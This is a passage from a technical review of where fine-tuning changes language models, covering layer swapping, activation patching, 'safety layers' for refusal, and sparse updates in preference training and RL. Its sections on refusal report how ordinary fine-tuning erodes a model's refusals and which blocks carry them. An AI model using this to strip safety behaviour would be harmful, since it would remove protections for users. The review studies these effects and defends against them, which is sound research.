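If larger relative updates near the output fully explained the slopes, the slopes should disappear under the control. These results for five models show that some did. For the language-modelling objective, BERT predicted masked words and the other models predicted the next token. SimCSE is a contrastive objective that trains a model to produce similar vectors for two versions of the same text and dissimilar vectors for different texts.

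| Model | Block design | Language modelling, standard | Language modelling, equal steps | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | −0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

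For OPT-125m, the language-modelling slope rose from 0.208 to 0.296, so larger updates near the output can't explain it. For Pythia-160m, the slope fell from 0.131 to about zero. Billa connects this difference to block design. In a sequential block, the feed-forward part receives the output of the attention part, whereas in a parallel block both parts receive the same input.

Across all the objectives, 10 of 12 slopes stayed positive in models with sequential blocks, compared with 3 of 8 in models with parallel blocks, and one of those 3 was only 0.018. This is limited evidence about block design, because only two of the models have parallel blocks and the models also differ in pretraining. The difference between sequential and parallel models narrows above 1 billion parameters.

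### What the control leaves open

Pythia changed most in the middle, even though its slope was zero. Under the control, its language-modelling distance was 0.37 at a depth of 0.10, 0.96 at 0.40 and 0.48 at the output. A straight line fitted to values that rise and then fall can have a slope of zero.

The control also made the models change more overall. Billa chose the 0.1% step to give about as much total change as standard training, but the average distance over the seven depths was five times as large as in the standard run for Pythia and 2.6 times as large for OPT. Because the distance can't go much above 1.41, large changes at every depth limit how much the distance can vary with depth. Comparing the two methods at points where the total change was equal would remove this problem.

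The methods also differed in their learning rates, but this mattered little. In the standard runs, but not the equal-step runs, Billa lowered the learning rate by 5% for each block further from the output, which by itself favours change near the output. In runs with the same learning rate in every block, the distances had slopes of 0.223 for OPT and 0.126 for Pythia, close to the standard values.

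A positive slope under the control is also harder to interpret because changes in earlier blocks carry through to later ones. When Billa froze the lower half of BERT-base's blocks, the representations at a depth of 0.40 still changed by 0.090, compared with 0.113 in the standard run. This change must have come from weights before the frozen blocks, presumably the embeddings. If every block adds a small change, the total can grow with depth even when all the blocks change equally. Applying random updates of the same relative size would show how much slope to expect from this accumulation alone.

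The contrastive results have a different weakness. Billa suggests that the early blocks of left-to-right models receive almost no gradient from these objectives, so the control mostly amplifies noise. Under SimCSE, Pythia's distances were between 1.08 and 1.20 at every depth, close to the value for unrelated representations. The negative slope is therefore weak evidence of where a useful change would take place.

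Billa did not test instruction tuning, and all the training text came from Wikipedia. The language-modelling results are the closest to SFT, which also trains the model to predict tokens, but SFT's example responses may differ more from the pretraining data than Wikipedia text does. In eight of nine models, slopes tended to be steeper for objectives further from the pretraining objective, so instruction tuning could produce a steeper slope than language modelling on Wikipedia did.

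### Similar activations, different features

Cosine similarity can miss changes that another method detects in the same vectors. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the vectors using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features match something a person can name, such as apologies or computer code.

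Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and measured changes at blocks 7, 13 and 22 of 26. The model had already been through instruction tuning. Google had trained the sparse autoencoders on that version, and Chopra kept them fixed. The largest ones describe each vector of 1,152 numbers using a dictionary of 262,144 features. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples and tool calling had 50. These are the cosine similarities between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training:

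| Task | Activations, block 7 | Activations, block 22 | Features, block 7 | Features, block 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activation vectors stayed very similar while the features diverged, especially at block 22. One reason is that a large component common to all vectors can hide changes in the rest. Suppose training changes a vector from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.99, but if the features depend only on the last two numbers, the similarity of the features is 0. A cosine similarity of 0.96 also allows a considerable change, since the difference between two vectors of equal length is then 28% as long as either one.

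But the feature scores may exaggerate the change. A feature is zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch it on or off. The autoencoders may also be less accurate on the fine-tuned model than on the one Google trained them on. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how far the features diverge without learning.

Chopra also looked for features that fine-tuning switched on or off. The procedure finds the main directions in which the activations changed and moves the original activations a little along each one. It then flags the directions that switch unusually many features and lists the ten features that each flagged direction switches most often. The refusal task had 30 listed features at block 7 and 10 at block 22. GSM8K had 10 and 20, the task on logical relations had 10 at both blocks, and tool calling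 had 10 and 50. Chopra concludes that safety training disproportionately affects earlier layers.

The feature counts don't support that conclusion, because each is ten times the number of flagged directions. For the refusal task, the procedure flagged three directions at block 7 and one at block 22. It flags a direction by comparing it with others in the same block, so the number flagged doesn't measure how much the block changed. By feature similarity, the refusal task also changed block 22 much more than block 7. Only 2 of the 30 features at block 7 concerned safety, and none of the 10 at block 22 did.

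Activations changed in simpler ways in early blocks than in later ones. In the refusal run, a single direction accounted for 89% of the variation in these changes at block 7, but 20% at block 22. For the other tasks, the figures were 68 to 79% at block 7 and 17 to 33% at block 22.

### The largest changes and the most useful ones

Harada and colleagues compared weight change with improvement in the same runs. Weights changed most near the output, but changes at a relative depth of 0.6 best predicted gains. This is evidence against using the size of a block's update to measure its importance, though it doesn't prove that the middle layers caused the gains.

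A small experiment by Billa applied LoRA only to the layers whose representations had changed most and compared this with applying it to random layers, keeping the number of trained weights equal. On BERT-base, adapting the most-changed layers gave a loss of 2.44 for predicting masked words, worse than the 2.31 for random layers. On Mamba, which has a different architecture, adapting the most-changed layers did better than adapting random ones in five of six comparisons. Applying LoRA to every layer at a lower rank did better than either selection in most cases.

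Mamba's changes were more concentrated near the output than BERT's, and Billa suggests that choosing layers by how much they change works best when the change is highly concentrated. These runs measured training objectives, not the quality of a model's replies. In OLMo2-13B, where weights also changed most near the output, training only the last tenth of the network gave a lower ToxiGen score than training any other segment.

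## Exchanging layers between models, and the layers behind refusal

The parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning don't necessarily produce its new behaviour. A more direct test is to move part of a fine-tuned model into its base model and check whether the behaviour moves too. Layer swapping does this with weights, while activation patching does it with activations, the vectors that the blocks compute for a particular text.

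### What an exchange can show

Layer swapping needs two models with the same architecture. The researcher copies the weights of some blocks from the fine-tuned model into the base model and, without further training, gives the hybrid the same test as the two originals. If the hybrid shows the behaviour added by fine-tuning, the changes in the copied blocks are enough to produce it. The reverse swap puts base blocks into the fine-tuned model. If the behaviour disappears, the changes in the replaced blocks were necessary, at least with the rest of the fine-tuned model in place.

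Copying fine-tuned layers into the base model can lead to the opposite conclusion from restoring base layers in the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning teaches block 10 to mark harmful requests and block 20 to refuse any request with that mark. Copying only one of these blocks into the base model produces no refusals, because refusal requires both. Restoring the base version of either block in the fine-tuned model removes every refusal for the same reason. A researcher who only copied blocks might conclude that neither matters, while one who only restored them might conclude that each accounts for the whole effect.

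A swap is easiest to interpret as a share of the difference between the two original models:

share recovered = (hybrid score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score).

If the base model refuses 20% of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model 60%, and the hybrid 50%, the copied blocks recover 75% of the difference. When the two original models have almost the same score, this share means little because its denominator, the difference between their scores, is close to zero.

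In activation patching, the researcher runs the fine-tuned model on a text and records the output vectors of one block, say block 8. The researcher then runs the base model on the same text, but replaces the output of its block 8 with the recorded vectors. The base model's later blocks process these vectors, and the researcher measures how much the model's final output changes.

The vectors recorded after block 8 include everything that earlier blocks added, so a large effect from patching them may not come from block 8 itself. If the researcher replaces the vectors for every token, the output is exactly that of a hybrid with the fine-tuned model's embeddings and blocks up to and including block 8, followed by the base model's later blocks. Patching at one depth therefore tests all the blocks up to that depth together. To isolate a single block, the researcher has to compare a patch just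 before it with a patch just after it.

Both methods are interventions, so they can support causal claims, which a correlation across training runs can't. But the effect still has to be larger than the noise in the test, and it has to come from what the transplanted part learned rather than from damage caused by combining parts that never trained together.

### Swaps that barely changed the scores

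Zhao and colleagues used layer swapping to look for a causal link between groups of blocks and performance, replacing blocks of the base models with their SFT counterparts and vice versa. In OLMo2-13B with the base model's output matrix, replacing the first 20% of the blocks lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, and replacing the last 20% lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle blocks raised it by 0.003.

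If these scores come from samples of 1,000 questions, the size used in some of the paper's other analyses, the changes amount to one, two and three questions. Suppose a swap changes whether 20 answers are right, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The net change then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 questions, so a gain of three could easily be due to chance. On the full MMLU test of about 14,000 questions, a gain of 0.003 would be 42 questions and could be real, but a loss of 0.001 would still be hard to tell from noise.

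Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but say the trend is consistent across datasets and models. A consistent trend would be better evidence than any one of these figures. But they also say that replacing middle blocks improves scores only "occasionally", and they give no margins of error for the swaps.

The paper suggests that the effects are small because the base and SFT models have similar representations. This is plausible, but it also means that the two models may differ too little on MMLU for a swap to recover much. The swap results cover six tests, but not IFEval, the instruction-following test that the paper uses elsewhere.

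Zhao and colleagues infer from these results that the last blocks depend closely on their neighbours, and that what the model learns in SFT may be mainly in the middle blocks. An experiment of this design could support such a claim, but changes of 0.001 to 0.003 are too small to do so. The paper's selective training experiment is still better evidence for the role of the middle blocks, because the differences there were much larger.

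### Patching preferences into a base model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used activation patching on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 16 blocks, and its instruction-tuned version. The test used 80 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people had marked one response as more helpful or less harmful than the other. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the measure is the margin

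m = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x).

If the two log-probabilities are −40 and −45, the margin is 5. If a patch changes them to −38 and −46, the margin rises to 8, so the effect of the patch is 3.

Patching activations from the tuned model into the base model raised the margin, and most of the effect came from layer 8 (counting from 0), just past the middle of the network. Partial patches, which mixed the two models' activations, had smaller effects. Replacing the base model's activations with random noise or with its own activations had almost no effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment passes through a narrow bottleneck in the middle of the model.

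The reverse patch counts against this conclusion, because putting the base model's activations into the tuned model hardly changed the margin. If everything the tuned model had learned about preferences passed through layer 8, base activations at that layer should have removed most of its preference for the better responses. The small effect suggests that the tuned model's later blocks can restore the preference by themselves. Chaudhury instead takes it as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction, from the tuned activations to the output.

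Chaudhury also predicted the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero. Layer 8 had a coefficient of −0.18 and every other layer had 0. The negative sign means that a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the change at this layer produces the alignment. The zeros are only weak evidence that the other layers don't matter, because distances at neighbouring layers are usually similar, and LASSO often keeps one of several similar predictors and drops the rest.

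In another experiment, Chaudhury patched in activations that the tuned model had produced on the preferred or the rejected response. Activations from the preferred response raised the margin, and those from the rejected response lowered it. This could happen without alignment, because activations contain information about the text that produced them. Patching in the base model's activations from the preferred response would show how much of the effect comes from the text.

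An approximation using four directions reproduced the effect of a full patch at layer 9, with averages of 161.6 and 160.3. This suggests that a few directions account for most of the effect, and it shows that a patch can work at a layer other than 8. The margin adds up log-probabilities over whole responses without adjusting for length, so a patch that makes every token less likely favours the shorter response. If the preferred response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 60, lowering every token's log-probability by 1 raises the margin by 20. The near-zero effect of random noise suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, but dividing each response's total log-probability by its number of tokens would be a more direct check.

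The result also can't be attributed to SFT alone. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of SFT, although one figure labels it "DPO". According to NVIDIA's *Model Information*, the Llama 3.2 models went through several rounds of post-training. Each round combined SFT with rejection sampling, which selects the best of several generated responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The patches can't separate the effects of these steps. Chaudhury notes that the study covers one model family, part of one dataset and only linear interventions on single layers, and that other models or prompts may give different results.

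### Locating the safety layers

Refusal is easier to study by exchanging layers than general preference is, because base and aligned models often differ greatly in how many harmful requests they refuse. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (published at ICLR in 2025), Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) located the blocks responsible for refusal in two steps, without training the model.

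The first step compares how a model processes harmful and ordinary prompts. Every prompt goes into the same template, which ends with the same token. The vector for that last token is therefore identical for all prompts before the first block, and any later difference comes from what the blocks add. Li and colleagues drew random pairs from 100 ordinary and 100 harmful prompts. At every block, they measured the angle between the vectors for two ordinary prompts and the angle between the vectors for an ordinary prompt and a harmful one. The gap is

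average angle (ordinary, harmful) − average angle (ordinary, ordinary).

If two ordinary prompts are 20 degrees apart on average and an ordinary and a harmful prompt are 35 degrees apart, the gap is 15 degrees. In the four aligned models, the gap was close to zero in the first few blocks, then widened quickly and levelled off. The blocks where it widened gave a first estimate of the range. Three of the models had public base versions, none of which showed a noticeable gap. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment created the safety layers.

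The gap doesn't show whether these blocks recognise harm or prepare the refusal. The last token's vector determines the first word of the response, and aligned models begin most refusals with the same few phrases. A gap could therefore appear because the model is about to write "I cannot". A base model might recognise a harmful request equally well but show no gap, because it hasn't been trained to refuse.

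In the second step, Li and colleagues adjusted the ends of the range to find the range that produced the most refusals. For each range they tried, they multiplied the weights in its blocks by a number slightly above 1, which strengthens those blocks' influence on the output, and counted refusals on 721 harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding verbs. Llama 2-7B-chat refused 169 of these prompts before any change, and 297 when they scaled blocks 6 to 14 by 1.15. Starting the range one block earlier cut the number to 189, and starting it one block later cut it to 268.

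They used harmless prompts because the aligned models already refused nearly all the harmful ones, which left little room for improvement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* that models represent wrongly refused prompts much like harmful ones, which somewhat supports this choice. But testing on harmless prompts identifies the range of layers that most increases refusal in general, including mistaken refusal.

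The method gave these ranges, counting blocks from 0:

| Model | Blocks in the model | Safety layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 0.19–0.41 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 0.19–0.47 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 0.33–0.67 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.34–0.50 |

Li and colleagues say the safety layers are in the middle of the model, but in three of the four models they are all in the first half. The location also depends on the method. Li and colleagues report that a concurrent study found entirely different safety layers in Llama 2-7B-chat by removing blocks and measuring how much less safe the model became. The two methods may measure different things, since removing a block also removes what it learned in pretraining.

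### What freezing the safety layers preserves

Fine-tuning an aligned model on new data can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. Li and colleagues tested whether freezing the safety layers prevents this. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples and measured the share of 520 harmful requests that it was willing to answer, so lower figures are better:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All blocks trained | Safety layers frozen | Earlier blocks frozen | Later blocks frozen |
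|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama 2-7B-chat | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

With the safety layers frozen, the share rose by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 25.5 points when all blocks were trained. The models still learned the new task about as well as with full fine-tuning. The overlap between their responses and the reference answers, measured from 0 to 1, was at most 0.022 lower, and it was slightly higher in three models. MMLU scores hardly differed.

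The number of frozen weights can't explain the result. In Llama 3, freezing the 19 blocks after the safety layers preserved far less refusal than freezing the 7 safety layers. Li and colleagues also froze the same proportion of neurons, using ones that an earlier study had identified as critical for safety. This gave almost no protection, with Llama 3 answering 43.7% of the harmful requests. These controls make the freezing results stronger evidence than ILA's freezing test that refusal depends on particular layers.

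It is not fully clear how far the protection extends. The learning rates in this experiment were between 0.0001 and 0.0006, which is high for full fine-tuning and may have made the loss of refusals unusually large. In a separate test at 0.00001, with harmful examples in the training data, freezing still helped, but less as the share of harmful examples grew. At the highest share tested, Llama 2-7B-chat answered 68.3% of harmful requests with the safety layers frozen and 93.5% without freezing.

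Freezing shows that changes to these blocks account for most of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal. It doesn't show that the blocks produce refusals alone, since they still depend on the blocks around them. Li and colleagues found some evidence about the rest of the network when they swapped the second half of Llama 3-8B-Instruct into the base model. The hybrid answered questions better but still couldn't refuse harmful ones, so the later blocks alone were not enough for refusal in that model.

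### Transplanting refusal into a base model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari tested where refusal is located by copying weights from aligned models into less aligned partners. One aligned model was RealSafe-R1-7B, a 28-block Qwen-based reasoning model further trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The other was a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks.

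They kept only harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and its partner answered. The number of refusals by a hybrid is therefore close to the share of the difference that the copied weights recover. The main experiments used up to 30 prompts per test. For the Qwen pair, Zong and colleagues repeated them with 100 harmful prompts, and 100 harmless ones that they selected in a similar way to study mistaken refusals:

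| Weights copied from the aligned model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention modules | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward modules | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |
| Five blocks at the start | 8 | 0 |
| Five blocks in the middle | 8 | 0 |
| Five blocks at the end | 8 | 0 |
| Feed-forward modules in blocks 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

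Copying the feed-forward modules restored far more refusals than copying the attention modules, as it did in every test on the Llama pair. Size may be part of the reason. In this Qwen design, the feed-forward modules have about seven times as many weights as the attention modules and restored 7.6 times as many refusals, so the two types were about equally effective per weight. In the Llama pair, they have about four times as many weights but restored 42 refusals over three tests, compared with 5 for attention. Size alone doesn't seem to explain that difference, although effects needn't grow in proportion to the number of weights.

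In this model, the transplanted weights that restore useful refusals also restore mistaken ones. Zong and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to be refused by mistake, so the figure of 33 isn't a rate for ordinary harmless prompts.

To compare depths, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward modules into groups of four neighbouring blocks. They used a greedy search, first copying the group that restored the most refusals, then repeatedly adding whichever remaining group helped most. The group in blocks 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three tests.

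The same group came first in all six searches, but the margins were tiny. In four searches it led by one prompt out of 30. In the other two it tied with other groups, once because no group restored any refusals, and the program broke the ties by counting other safe answers. With 100 prompts, blocks 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and blocks 20 to 23 restored 11, a difference that could easily be chance. The agreement across searches is better evidence than any of these margins, though searches on the same model pair aren't independent.

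Blocks 8 to 11 may be the best single group, but their feed-forward modules alone restored only 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 61 for all the feed-forward modules. In the Llama pair, no single group restored more than 2 refusals out of 30 on any test, while all the groups together restored 21 out of 30 on one test. As in the example of two blocks that are useless without each other, the groups worked much better together than alone. This fits a behaviour that needs changes at several depths, with the middle blocks contributing somewhat more than the rest.

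Adding more aligned weights sometimes reduced refusals. In the larger test, the best six of the seven groups restored 64 refusals and all seven restored 61. Such drops occurred in five of the six original searches, and Zong and colleagues take them as evidence that the groups interact. The groups probably do interact, but the search method also makes a drop at the end more likely. Each step keeps the highest-scoring of several options, and some of that score is luck because the models generate responses partly at random. The final step has only one option, so its score isn't raised in this way. Repeating the test on new prompts with the six groups already chosen would remove this bias.

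The two refusal studies agree fairly well on depth. Blocks 8 to 11 fall within the safety layers of both Llama models that Li and colleagues studied. The studies also agree that later blocks can't restore refusal in a Llama model. On one test, the first half of the aligned Llama restored 18 refusals out of 30 and the second half restored none. But in the Qwen pair, the second half restored more than the first, so the location seems to vary between model families or kinds of safety training. Chopra used sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after refusal training, and also found no reliable evidence of a single location.

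Zong and colleagues describe the aligned model in the Llama pair as a further fine-tuned version of Meta's instruction-tuned model. If its partner was the plain base model, as the name suggests, the copied weights also contain everything Meta changed in post-training. The transplant would then show where refusal is after all that training, without separating the effect of the later safety data from that of Meta's post-training. Zong and colleagues say their results cover only two pairs of similar size and a filtered set of prompts, and may not hold for other models or ordinary use.

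### Locating a behaviour and choosing where to train

Even when a behaviour has been reliably located in a model, that location may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed this for facts. It started from causal tracing, a kind of activation patching within one model. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the researcher disturbs the vectors for the tower's name until the model no longer answers "Paris". The researcher then restores the original vectors at one place at a time to see which places bring the answer back.

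Researchers had used such results to decide which layers to edit to change a fact. But Hase and colleagues found that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing had located the fact. Edits to feed-forward weights in early and middle layers worked well even when tracing had located the fact in other layers. The result held for several methods of locating and editing facts, and for different models and datasets.

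This can happen because all the blocks add to the same main vector. Suppose block 15 normally supplies the answer "Paris". An edit to block 5 could change what block 15 receives, and an edit to block 20 could add enough of "Rome" to outweigh "Paris". Both edits would succeed, even though tracing correctly identifies block 15 as the source of the original answer.

The objection applies to most of the layer-exchange studies. A patch at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B doesn't show that preference training should target layer 8, and a transplant of blocks 8 to 11 doesn't show that safety training should be limited to those blocks. Other blocks might learn to produce the same behaviour if only they were trained, as LISA's results with randomly chosen blocks suggest for conversation.

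It applies less to the freezing experiments, because Li and colleagues tested the intervention they recommend. They located a range of blocks, froze it during fine-tuning, and compared the result with freezing other blocks. Freezing the range helped preserve refusal in the four models, whether or not the method correctly explains how refusal works. But the blocks that must stay fixed to preserve refusal may not be the only ones, or the best ones, in which a base model could learn it.

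Testing this would require training base models to refuse harmful requests, updating only the proposed safety layers in one run and only another range of the same size in each of the others. Each range would need its own learning rate, and the tests would have to count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If several ranges learned to refuse equally well, the safety layers would be where existing models happened to learn refusal, and developers would have no reason to limit safety training to them.

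## Preference training, reinforcement learning and reasoning data

Most studies of layer importance use SFT. Developers usually follow SFT with preference training or reinforcement learning (RL), and many also use SFT to train models on long worked solutions. A small set of layers that is enough for ordinary SFT may not be enough for these kinds of training, or the best layers may be at a different depth.

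### Preference training near the input

For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, DPO lowers the loss

L = −log σ(β·[log(P_θ(y⁺|x) / P_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(P_θ(y⁻|x) / P_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where P_ref is the model before preference training and β is a fixed number. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 4, the bracket equals 6. With β = 0.01, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.664. Only the difference between the two responses matters, whereas SFT rewards the model for making one response likely.

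In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) first trained the Llama 3.1-8B base model on conversations with ordinary SFT. They then used DPO on preference pairs to train only the first block, the first three, the last block or the last three of the model's 32 blocks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias towards long replies.

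| Blocks trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 3.06% | 2.79% | 3.6% | 6.99 |
| Last block | 4.03% | 4.87% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
| Last three blocks | 4.05% | 4.96% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| First block | 14.94% | 13.93% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
| First three blocks | 16.38% | 15.51% | 25.3% | 7.40 |
| All blocks | 20.16% | 15.02% | 26.2% | 7.66 |

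The MT-Bench scores in the first and last rows are for the first turn of each conversation, and the others appear to be too.

Training only the first block gave 94% of the gain from full DPO on Arena-Hard and 69% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Training only the last block gave 20% and 6%. A single block can therefore provide much of the benefit of preference training, but the amount depends heavily on the block's position.

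Zhu and colleagues used this result to design an adapter. They inserted a copy of the first block in front of the original blocks and set the output matrices of the copy's attention and feed-forward parts to zero, so that at first it added nothing to the vectors. They trained only the copy. Four Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher with the adapter than with full DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and 0.4 to 1.8 points lower on Arena-Hard.

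The adapter did worse in longer conversations. On the second turn of MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.01 after SFT, 7.80 after full DPO and 6.70 with the adapter. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. But full DPO raised the score with the same data, so restricting the adapter to one block probably contributed.

Their learning-rate tests also show how easily a comparison between one block and a whole network can mislead. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.01:

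| Learning rate | Adapter only | All blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 20.66% | 12.05% |
| 0.0000005 | 17.53% | 25.20% |

The adapter is ahead by 8.6 points at the higher rate and behind by 7.7 at the lower one. The experiment on the first and last blocks of Llama used the higher rate for both. That rate may have been too high for the last block, since training it lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.99 to 5.67. A lower rate might have avoided this drop, though it would not necessarily have produced the gains seen with the first block.

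### Does preference training use different layers?

The DPO result appears to conflict with Mid-Block tuning, which freezes the first fifth of the network during SFT. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't train any middle blocks, so their experiment can't show whether training the first block works better than training a middle one. In both studies, training only the last blocks worked badly.

The first block may also have an advantage unrelated to preferences. Every later block processes the changes it makes, while changes made by the last block pass through only a final rescaling step and the output matrix. Or the advantage could be specific to the Llama model. Supervised training of one feed-forward matrix near the input of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct beat LoRA applied throughout the network, so this model's early layers may be good places for either supervised or preference training.

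Activation patching in Llama-3.2-1B suggested that preferences depend on the middle layers, but that model's post-training combined SFT and DPO. Training blocks at every depth of one model with each objective separately would distinguish the effect of the objective from that of the model.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

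Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL, in which they include preference methods such as DPO. RL left 68.5 to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through about 8,000 RL steps without any SFT, 86% were unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues examined how the changed weights were distributed across layers in one model trained with DPO and one trained with PRIME, an RL algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the figures above don't mean that RL changes only a few layers.

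The percentage of weights that training changes doesn't show whether the changes are concentrated in a few layers. Suppose a network has 200 matrices of equal size, and training changes 20% of its weights. If it changes every weight in 40 matrices, freezing the other 160 would block none of the changes. If it instead changes 20% of the weights in every matrix, freezing any 160 would block 80% of the changes.

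Sparse updates are also different from LoRA's low-rank updates. A three-by-three update that changes only the diagonal leaves six of nine weights untouched but has full rank, while adding 1 to every weight changes all nine but is an update of rank one. Mukherjee and colleagues report ranks for four models, whose updates had 99.2 to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. This doesn't show that every direction in the update matters, because scattered rounding differences can also produce a high rank.

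Mukherjee and colleagues infer that all layers must be updated to recover the behaviour of the fully trained model. But layers that change during full training don't necessarily have to change, because the remaining weights can compensate when some are frozen.

To test whether the changed weights are enough, they returned to the starting model after a full training run and trained only the weights that had changed. With PRIME, this gave 72.2% on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style maths problems, compared with 69.8% for full training. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3% for full training.

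This is good evidence that training the selected weights is enough, but not that they work better than other weights, because they were compared with full training and not with random subsets of the same size. In the RL experiments on small Qwen models, nearly all random subsets did at least as well as full training.

Mukherjee and colleagues also say that the two runs produced nearly identical models, since 90.5% of the weights matched for PRIME. Most of these matches were guaranteed, because the weights outside the subnetwork had barely changed in the first run and were fixed in the second. If the subnetwork held 23% of the weights, as in the published PRIME model, about 41% of the weights inside it ended with different values in the two runs. All the weights matched at a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but many RL updates may be smaller than that. Measuring how many weights in the starting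 model also match at this tolerance would show how informative the result is.

### What numerical precision explains

Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. They counted two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Later studies dispute how much of the sparsity comes from this format.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains how dense updates can look sparse. The training program keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and rounds it to bfloat16 when the model runs. Rounding removes changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. That weight has to move in the same direction for about 80 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, or about 8 steps at 0.00001, before its bfloat16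 value changes.

The paper identifies the learning rate as the main influence on sparsity. In its GRPO tests, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. RL usually uses lower rates than SFT, so the difference in sparsity between them may come largely from step size.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) supports this explanation by comparing the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after each update in five RL settings. Sparsity was weak in the 32-bit weights and appeared mainly after they were converted to a less precise format. In a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16, only 2.4% of the weights changed per update, and in bfloat16 even fewer did. These figures are for single updates, so they can't be compared directly with the changes over a whole training run.

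*The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure that accounts for how bfloat16 spacing grows with the size of a weight. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can hide a real change in a weight near 0.001, where neighbouring values are only about 0.000008 apart. With the new measure, RL still left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for SFT. The fixed tolerance therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. But the measure compares rounded weights, so it doesn't show that the 32-bit updates are sparse.

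*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of parameters changed in every Qwen3-14B variant it examined, whether trained by RL or SFT. *The Path Not Taken* found that 68.3% of parameters stayed the same in a Qwen3-14B model trained with GRPO. The figures probably differ this much because the two papers used different rules for counting a parameter as changed.

Sparsity that comes from rounding is still meaningful, because a weight change that disappears in the conversion to bfloat16 has no effect on the model's output at that precision. But this sparsity depends on the number format and the size of the weights as well as on what the model learned.

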